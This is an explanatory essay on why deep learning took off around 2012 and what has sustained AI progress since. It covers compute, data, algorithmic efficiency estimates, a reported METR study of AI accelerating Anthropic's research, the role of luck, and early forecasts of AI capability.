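None of these fields took off with neural networks before cheap GPUs arrived. Speech recognition already had the data and basic methods, and it took off within about five years of the GPUs' arrival. Image recognition took off once ImageNet was ready too. Some neural networks succeeded earlier, but on tasks that needed little computing. LeCun's networks read checks in the 1990s, and TD-Gammon, an IBM program, learned backgammon in 1992 by playing against itself. This pattern is the strongest reason to treat cheap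 parallel computing as the binding condition for the takeoff of 2010 to 2012.

Part of the case for data comes from AlexNet's designers, Krizhevsky and colleagues, who call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient" in the 2017 reprint of their paper. The Caltech 101 experiment supports this claim for photographs. But in the same paper they say GPU memory and training time mainly limited the size of their network, and they expected better results from faster GPUs as well as from larger datasets. Jitendra Malik, in Communications of the ACM, credits computation and technical innovations alongside data.

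*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short Edge essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross, makes a broader argument for data. It compares the dates of six famous advances with the dates of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
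| Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet at image recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | Under 3 |

The essay concludes that datasets may have been the limiting factor. But it doesn't date the hardware, which might have been just as recent. Deep Blue ran on hundreds of specially built chess chips, and the graphics cards that trained AlexNet had been on sale for less than two years. The six cases are also famous successes with recent datasets, so they leave out fields where researchers had the data long before the breakthrough, as they did with Switchboard and the Protein Data Bank. The essay also dates human-level speech recognition to 1994, but in 2011 Microsoft's deep network still got 18.5% of the words in telephone conversations wrong.

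Ideas alone don't explain the timing of the takeoff in images and speech well, because the main ones were about 20 years old. Newer ideas reduced the compute researchers needed, which may have brought the takeoff forward by several years. They also contributed a great deal after it began. Epoch AI estimates from about a hundred computer vision models that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. But that estimate covers progress on ImageNet when the field was already growing quickly, so it is little evidence of what started the growth.

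Willingness to spend cannot explain the start either, since AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000 together. In principle, enough money could have bought similar computing power years earlier. In 1997, an American government supercomputer called ASCI Red could already do about a trillion operations a second, roughly as many as AlexNet's cards. But it cost around $50 million, and its owners wanted it for simulating nuclear weapons. Researchers lacked this much computing power at a price a university laboratory could pay to test an unfashionable method.

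Money matters more for language. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Language models in 2017 used much less compute than the largest models of other kinds, so developers already had the chips to make them bigger. GPT-3 probably cost a few million dollars to train in 2020. At 2016 prices, the same compute would have cost about three times as much, which Google could easily have afforded. But the transformer wasn't published until 2017, and an LSTM would have needed many times more compute to do as well. Even after that, companies had little reason to spend millions of dollars on one language model until they had seen from smaller ones that size helped.

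## What has kept AI's growth going

AI's growth began with AlexNet, which needed two cheap graphics cards, a labeled dataset and ideas that were mostly 20 years old. Continuing that growth soon took more training compute than a university could afford, and companies paid for it. Since 2024, capability has grown even faster, although the growth of training compute is not known to have sped up. Better training methods are the most likely cause, and AI models now help develop them, at least at Anthropic.

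### Testing for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, added another data point and repeated the process. A curve that fits random variation in the past data does badly on this test.

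On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do this largely by trial and error. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of the exact rate.

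WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and trial and error works best. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may have sped up less, or not at all.

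The acceleration is more certain than its date. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. April is five months before o1-preview's release, so either something else contributed or the estimated date is slightly off. Ho and colleagues also got April 2024 from an earlier version of the index. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

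In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, which gives a k of about 2.8. That is more than twice the rate for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Some of the difference could come from the artifact that Nguyen and Fithian found in tasks of two to 30 minutes, because models' time horizons passed through part of that range in 2024.

### Compute and algorithmic progress

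Larger training runs do not seem to explain the reasoning models' gains. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25% within a year. It attributes this and similar improvements largely to better methods.

Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold yearly efficiency gain by separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. To measure the effect of compute, they compared models within families of Meta's Llama models, which differ in size but share the same training methods. Within a family, ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.39 points on their scale. Among the most capable models of all kinds, better methods added about 0.30 points a year at a fixed amount of compute. One year of better methods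 therefore raised capability as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

The best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 points a year in total, so algorithms supplied a little over half of the growth. But the estimates vary widely. The three Llama families gave central estimates of fourfold, fivefold and 20-fold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The 20-fold figure comes from Llama 3.1, where extra compute seemed to help least, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

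*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead used METR's time horizons to estimate the gain at about 3.5-fold a year.

"Catch-up" estimates, which measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, are higher. In a December 2025 essay, the researcher Aaron Scher suggested that the rate could be as high as 60-fold a year. But later, smaller models are often trained on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. If a model trained with 10^24 operations matches one trained with 10^26 by learning from its answers, it seems 100 times as efficient, but nobody could have made it that way without first training the larger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon competitors will copy a capability, but they overstate how much the compute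 needed to reach a new one has fallen.

| Estimate | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, from time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2- to 37-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3- to 40-fold |
| Scher, catch-up | Up to 60-fold | |

### Why better methods still need compute

Training a finished model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Whitfill and colleagues take that share to be about a tenth. Most of the rest goes into experiments, because researchers have to try out new methods and many of the trials fail. Epoch AI found that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A developer could therefore hold its training runs at 10^26 operations while its total use of compute kept multiplying. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer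 a question, and that doesn't count as training compute either.

Some methods also help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, which makes it hard to divide the credit between methods and compute. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for small models but cuts it by nine-tenths for large ones. Two developers could then end up with the same model but divide the credit differently. One that scales up before adopting the method will credit it with a tenfold gain. One that adopts the method before scaling up will credit it with only a twofold gain, and credit the other fivefold to the extra compute. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale, so their sixfold figure rests on the assumption that it doesn't.

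A company with plenty of compute but no new methods would therefore have progressed more slowly since 2024. So would a company with clever researchers but without the compute to run their experiments, and the shortage would have slowed it more over time.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen to the time horizon if compute stopped growing so quickly. Their model has two equations. The first is

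Y = F(A · C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly gains get harder to find. The equation is close to Bloom and colleagues' equation for research productivity, with experiments in place of researchers. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

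Now suppose that compute for training and for experiments both grow at a rate g. The time horizon then grows at

ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

where ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. If g falls by half, so does the growth of the time horizon, because slower growth in compute also slows the search for better algorithms.

The model fits past growth reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, increasing both kinds of compute tenfold makes the time horizon about 7.7 times as long, with a factor of 2.8 from larger training runs and 2.7 from better algorithms. In OpenAI's records from 2018 to 2025, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

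To check that ε stays constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. But the test covers only two families, the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens a little at the top.

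The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching one month with an 80% success rate would take seven years longer than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays would be longer, and even a one-week time horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

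These dates already look too late. The forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months, but on METR's newer estimate the time horizon has doubled roughly every three months since 2024. The model could explain this only if growth in OpenAI's compute for training and experiments had also sped up much more, or if reasoning models had raised ε or λ/β. Even with a faster starting rate, slower growth in compute would still slow progress, by an amount that depends on how much research needs experiments.

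A more important assumption is that the supply of research labor hardly matters. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that included human researchers, whose number at OpenAI was growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But AI models that do research could add labor much faster than any company can hire people.

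### AI's contribution to AI research

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

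METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

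The comparison period began around the time of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, so this seems to be a further acceleration. But METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the speed-up is a return to normal. The index also consists of easily checked tasks, as three of Epoch AI's measures largely do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have supplied much of the underlying steady growth. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the change, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

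Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects in informal polls. Users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A METR survey (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. They estimated a larger gain in speed, about threefold.

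A 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole process would take half as long. The unchanged part could include waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. Models could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although there were signs that they could soon.

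Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had also declined to share information with METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers "a road map" to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

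Even the unredacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The public figure of 1.9 is based on benchmark scores, so it is easier to establish than the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, which depends more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have set out to confirm what it already believed. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

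### A new loop and its limits

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton designed AlexNet without an AI model to write their code or suggest experiments. By the early 2020s, better models were bringing in money for more chips. Models now also do some of the work of improving the next models. This feedback loop can run faster than the one that depends on buying more chips, because it doesn't require building factories.

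The faster growth will last only if AI's contribution to research keeps growing. If AI made every researcher several times as productive and then stopped improving, algorithmic progress would speed up, then slow toward its old rate as the easier gains ran out. One year of data from one company is not enough to distinguish a temporary boost from a permanent change.

The estimates for OpenAI give a rough idea of how strong the loop would have to be. With λ/β at 0.95, research effort has to slightly more than double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figure implies that effort had to rise by only 15% per doubling. The OpenAI estimate also gives labor about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and compute one-third, so with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would have to triple the effective supply of research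 labor. Twice the efficiency might let a company run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the rest of the increase would have to come from each one being better at research. These parameters are very uncertain, and small changes in them determine whether the loop speeds up or dies down without new hardware.

The supply of hardware is still growing, which makes the requirement easier to meet. But hardware could become the main constraint if AI produces ideas faster than companies can test them. Progress in fusion slowed when each further gain required a machine that took decades to build. AI researchers can still learn a lot from small experiments, but if the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in the largest training runs, researchers will have fewer chances to find those methods.

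METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, according to thezvi. The study covers only one company, so other developers may be getting more or less from AI than Anthropic is.

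People could also slow the loop on purpose. On September 12, while METR was examining Anthropic's data, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. OpenAI was still aiming to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

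## Was the timing luck?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a designer of AlexNet and then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether it was odd that the data, the GPUs and the transformer had all arrived at the same time. Sutskever agreed that it was, but less so than it looks, because cheaper transistors had led to both the data and the GPUs. Histories of the people involved give luck a much larger role, because most of their colleagues thought they were on the wrong track.

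### How unlikely the coincidence was

Suppose three events are each equally likely to happen at any time in a 40-year period, and none of them affects the others. The chance that all three fall within some five-year span is

3r² − 2r³

where r is the span as a share of the whole period, here 1/8. Any of the three events can come first, and each of the others then has a chance of about r of following within five years, which gives 3r². The 2r³ corrects for cases in which the first event comes so late that the 40 years run out. The answer is 4.3%, or about one in 23.

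The three inputs Patel named were further apart than that. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, Li's team published ImageNet in 2009, and Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. The transformer came too late to explain AlexNet's success in 2012, and counting a different idea in its place changes the odds a great deal.

| Idea counted with CUDA and ImageNet | Year of idea | Span of all three | Chance of a span this short |
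|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 2012 | 6 years | 6% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 11 years | 19% |
| Convolutional network trained with backpropagation | 1989 | 20 years | 50% |

The main ideas behind AlexNet were already about 20 years old or more, so the only coincidence to explain is that the GPUs and the labeled photographs arrived close together. The chance that two independent events fall within five years of each other is 2r − r², or 23%, where r is the gap divided by the length of the whole period considered. For the actual gap of three years, the chance is 14%, which is unusual but not astonishing.

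Hindsight also makes the coincidence look bigger. AlexNet depended on digital cameras and programming languages too, but they had been around for so long that nobody lists them among its inputs. When a list includes only recent inputs, they will always look clustered in time. And if a field takes off when its last missing input arrives, that input will always seem to have come just in time.

The web already held more than enough text for the language model training runs that developers could afford, so the text didn't arrive just in time.

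### Cheaper transistors as a common cause

In Sutskever's account, smaller transistors made computers cheap enough for ordinary people to own. People with computers wanted to connect them, which led to the internet, and the internet filled with data. Smaller transistors also made graphics chips more powerful. Chipmakers needed a use for that power and found a good one in games, and Nvidia later opened its chips to other kinds of calculation.

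A common cause of this kind can make two things more likely to happen close together without making them happen in the same year. Suppose cheap transistors only ensured that useful GPUs and large photo collections would both appear between 1996 and 2010. The chance that they would arrive within five years of each other then rises from 23% to 56%.

The link from transistors to data is strong for photographs and web pages. Billions of people could not have posted pictures without cheap computers and cameras, and a digital camera's sensor is a chip. The history was a little less simple than Sutskever's version, though. The American government paid for ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, which began connecting research computers in 1969, several years before personal computers went on sale. Cheap transistors therefore better explain why so many people came online than why there was an open network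 for them to join.

Other kinds of data didn't follow the same schedule. The Switchboard recordings of speech existed before most households were online, and robotics still lacks comparable data. Sutskever told Patel that OpenAI had dropped robotics because even 100 robots would have been a giant operation and still wouldn't have produced much data. So the common cause explains photographs and web text, which people produced in huge quantities once they had computers, but not AI's data in general.

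The link from transistors to GPUs has a weak point because it depended on people buying the chips. Film studios, oil companies and weather forecasters also wanted parallel computing, but they were a far smaller market than gamers. Sutskever conceded that without gaming, GPUs might have come five or ten years later. A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Moore's law would have closed the roughly tenfold gap between a 2012 GPU and an ordinary processor in six or seven years, making a network like AlexNet equally practical on ordinary processors by about 2019. A laboratory with more money could have shortened the wait by buying more processors, although splitting one network across many machines was hard.

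Games were therefore a piece of luck that brought AI's takeoff forward by perhaps five years. This is the part of the "hardware lottery" that affected the date, because the trend in transistors would have produced enough computing power even without games.

Sutskever began his answer by asking what had driven the data, the GPUs and the transformers, but he never returned to the transformers. Cheap transistors cannot explain the older ideas, since the method behind backpropagation is older than the microprocessor. Cheap transistors contributed more to the newer ideas. Researchers with GPUs could test far more designs, and the transformer was attractive partly because it used parallel chips efficiently.

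### Three people who persisted

Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, credits the takeoff to Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang and Fei-Fei Li, who all ignored prevailing opinion. Hinton worked at four research institutions between 1976 and 1986 because he had trouble finding an academic home for neural networks. Huang kept paying for CUDA while investors complained and board members worried about a hostile takeover. In 2007, a few months into the ImageNet project, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far."

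Li's project continued to look like a mistake for years. A conference accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009, but only for a poster session. The contest drew fewer entries in its second year than in its first, the winner barely improved on the previous one, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. Lee took a Princeton course on AI in the fall of 2008, in the same building where Li's team was working on ImageNet, and came away thinking of neural networks as a backwater.

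If each of the three had a 50% chance of giving up, the chance that all of them would persist was only one in eight. But this assumes that nobody else could have done the same work. If three people or groups could have filled each role, each with a 50% chance of persisting, the chance that every role would have at least one who persisted was (7/8)³, or 67%.

Other people could have filled these roles, though some roles would have been harder to fill than others. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, released its own tools for general computing on graphics chips in November 2006, the same month that Nvidia announced CUDA. Cireșan's group won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on GPUs, and its program made fewer mistakes than people did. Several speech laboratories were moving to deep networks by then. Li would have been the hardest to replace, because no other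 group's collection of labeled photographs was both as large and as clean.

Stories about persistence also leave out the people who persisted and were wrong. Douglas Lenat began building Cyc, a huge database of common-sense rules, in 1984 and worked on it for most of four decades, but it never set off anything like the takeoff in neural networks. If enough researchers persist with enough unpopular methods, one of them is likely to have picked the right one. A reader who commented on Lee's article argued that the skeptics had been correct about each component, because none of them worked well until somebody combined them.

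### How soon somebody else would have done it

Patel also asked what would have happened if Sutskever, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never lived. Sutskever guessed that progress would have been delayed by about a year, or a "modest number of years" at most. GPUs would have kept improving, so training a large network would have taken less and less skill. ImageNet was very hard to use when it first came out, but after a few more years anyone could have downloaded it and experimented with it.

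Sutskever had no obvious motive to play down his own importance, which makes his guess more credible. But he was asked to imagine only the absence of people who worked on neural networks. He took ImageNet for granted and assumed that GPUs would keep improving, so his guess doesn't cover a world without Li or Huang.

The best-known evidence that other people would have stepped in is how often simultaneous discoveries occur. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) notes. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley found two or more near-simultaneous inventors behind almost every important technology he surveyed. Kelly (2010) went furthest, concluding from such cases that if history ran again,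 much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that even a discovery made by only one scientist could have been made by others. *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) treats the single discovery as the exception that needs explaining. His evidence included the work of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left many findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Merton also argued, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, that scientists worry so much about priority because they know a rival could make the discovery first.

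That makes the theory hard to test. If a discovery made by two people confirms it, and a discovery made by one is treated as a case in which the others came too late, no list of discoveries can count against it. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) raises a related problem, which is that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions nobody has properly identified, because we know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed.

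We also can't judge how common simultaneous discovery is from lists of famous cases. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that started from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, which has unusually complete records, multiple teams worked independently on the same structure for 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patent applications.

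Some of these figures are too low because researchers tend to drop a project once they hear that someone has finished it. The patent system also rewards only one team even when several had the same idea, as INSEAD Knowledge points out.

Clancy uses the figures to estimate roughly how long the world would wait for a missing discovery. If somebody else has a chance p of making it each year, the chance that nobody has made it after 20 years is (1 − p)^20.

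| Yearly chance | Chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 27 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |
| 50% | About one in a million | 1 |

Sutskever's one-year delay therefore requires a yearly chance of about 50%, some 20 times the rate for ordinary papers. Important problems do attract more people. In structural biology, the protein with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as a typical one. But Clancy adds that this protects against long delays only when an idea's importance is visible in advance. Few people work on an idea that looks unpromising, so if they give up, it may go undeveloped for a long time.

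Neural networks before 2012 were partly that kind of idea. Sutskever told Patel that the great conceptual advance was realizing that a big network trained with backpropagation could do many things, which people had missed for a long time.

Unlike most overlooked ideas, this one got easier to test every year. Suppose the chance that another group would demonstrate it was only 5% in the first year after 2012. If that yearly chance stayed the same, the cumulative chance would reach 50% in the fourteenth year. If it doubled every two years along with computing power, the cumulative chance would reach 50% in the sixth. And 5% is surely too low a starting point, given the traffic-sign contest and the speech laboratories. A delay of one to five years seems reasonable, with the shorter end more likely if only Hinton's group were missing.

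### Inventions that came late

Some inventions were delayed far longer than that. John Kay's flying shuttle, which carries the thread across a loom, was mostly wood and string, so weavers had the materials for centuries before Kay patented it in 1733. Merton accepted that scientists could have made some discoveries generations or even centuries earlier, because the main ingredients were already there. AI has examples with shorter delays, such as dropout, which a 1989 workstation could have run.

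Periods when scientists could not read each other's work give more systematic evidence. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when enemy journals arrived more than a year late. Citations to work from the other side fell by 85%, and the subjects of the two sides' papers grew steadily less similar until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, because Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

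But the effect on mathematics as a whole is less clear. The number of American papers, and of citations to them, hardly changed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Perhaps each side had already learned the other's most important ideas or found them independently. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow in much the same way if history were rerun, though its branches and twigs would differ.

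If a discovery needs both its prerequisites and enough people looking for it, that would explain why some inventions come later than they could have and others are made by several people at once. Merton named both conditions. Most of the prerequisites for using neural networks in image recognition existed long before many researchers paid attention to the approach.

### What one case can settle

Historians have had a similar argument about why the industrial revolution began in England instead of France. Many assumed that because England was first, its economy must have had some advantage, and they looked for it. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1977, Crafts argued that this reasoning is unsound.

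Economists would normally estimate the effect of each possible cause by comparing many countries, with an error term for whatever the causes leave unexplained. They can't do that here because there was only one first industrial revolution. If invention is partly random, the country with the lower chance of industrializing first can still do so. Crafts compared this to Walsall, a minor football club, knocking the much stronger Arsenal out of the FA Cup. That result doesn't show that Walsall would have beaten Arsenal most of the time.

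England's win is weak evidence that it was the favorite, so Crafts slightly overstated his case when he maintained that nothing can be learned from the result about the odds beforehand. Suppose England had either a 60% or a 40% chance of winning, and the two possibilities seemed equally likely at first. After England wins, the probability that it was the favorite rises from 50% to 60%. That is far too small a change to support a theory of what made England special.

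France was also a serious rival. Total production grew by 69% in France and 67% in Britain between 1700 and 1780, according to figures that Crafts took from Rostow. French inventors came close to inventing the spinning jenny, one of the machines that started factory production of cotton, at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Once England had the first machines, further inventions became more likely there, so historians can mistake the results of its early success for the causes. England's lead in 1790 is therefore poor evidence about its chances in 1740.

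Crafts did not claim that the industrial revolution was pure chance or that France was the more likely winner. Others think England's lead has a definite explanation. In his *Keynes Lecture in Economics*, Allen (2009) attributes much of that lead to Britain's unusual structure of wages and prices. Crafts later reviewed recent explanations of this kind in *Industrialization* (2014).

The most useful step in the 1975 paper is to separate "why in England?" from "why in the eighteenth century?" Suppose that from 1700 onward, Europe had a 4% chance each year of producing the decisive inventions. There was then a 98% chance that they would appear by 1800, even if no country was more likely than the others to make them and nobody could have predicted the decade.

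### Whether, when and who

Whether neural networks would take off at all depended little on luck, provided chips kept improving and people kept posting online. By 2011, several groups on two continents were training large networks on GPUs, in more than one field. With only one history to look at, we cannot rule out that everyone could have given up on neural networks for good, but each further year of cheaper computing would have made that less likely.

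Luck had a larger effect on when the takeoff happened. Without gaming, cheap parallel chips might have come five to ten years later. Without ImageNet or the pioneers, the delay in image recognition would probably have been shorter. These delays would have overlapped, so if GPUs had come seven years late and ImageNet three, image recognition would have been delayed by about seven years, not ten. Luck could also have brought the takeoff forward, particularly in speech, where the recordings were ready. But it could hardly have done so by decades, because in the 1990s only a supercomputer could match AlexNet's two graphics cards.

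Luck mostly determined who led the takeoff. Cireșan's group had many of the same methods a year before AlexNet, but it won a narrower contest that fewer people noticed. AlexNet's success then brought further advantages, as in Crafts's account of England. Other teams copied the Toronto group's methods, and Nvidia's chips became the standard for training neural networks.

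## Could the takeoff have been predicted?

A few people predicted decades in advance that AI would become powerful in the early twenty-first century, mostly by following the price of computing. None of them named 2012 or described anything much like AlexNet. Most long-range forecasts also predicted when AI would match people rather than when fast growth would begin, so they are a better test of the reasoning about the takeoff than of whether its date could be predicted.

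### Forecasts from the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to faster computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used this idea to work out a date:

1. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
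2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. A machine that fast will make economic sense once it costs about $1,000. The price trend gives the date.

In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. AI programs then typically had about 500 million, so hardware had to improve 200,000-fold, or by 17.6 doublings. Moravec thought computing power was doubling every year, which would have put the date at 2016. Doubling every 18 months, as in the 1980s, gives 2024, and every two years gives 2033. He settled on the 2020s.

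Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate changes the predicted date only slightly. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as Moravec estimated, the date moves only five years later, assuming computing power doubles every 18 months.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a gaming card, the RTX 4090, for $1,599, less than $1,000 in 1998 money. It could do about 83 trillion operations a second, though these are not quite the same as the instructions he counted. A desktop CPU of that year could do only about two trillion, so the forecast came true on time because of GPUs, which he did not mention.

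Moravec also expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers got faster. He thought large central computers would train programs on huge datasets and companies would then copy the results into many cheaper machines, which is roughly how AI companies work today. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, whereas companies now spend far more than that on AI. He was also writing about humanlike robots, and robots still lag behind.

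The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His figure was 200 times Moravec's, yet he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020, because he thought the growth rate of computing would keep rising. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2020 was more than 500 times slower than that figure. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029.

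Kurzweil also made many more specific predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers judged 172 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated only 30% true or weakly true. Kurzweil himself rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. His predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers rated 24% of them true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Many of the misses were about virtual reality. He did expect neural networks to be widely used, but he expected the same of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution.

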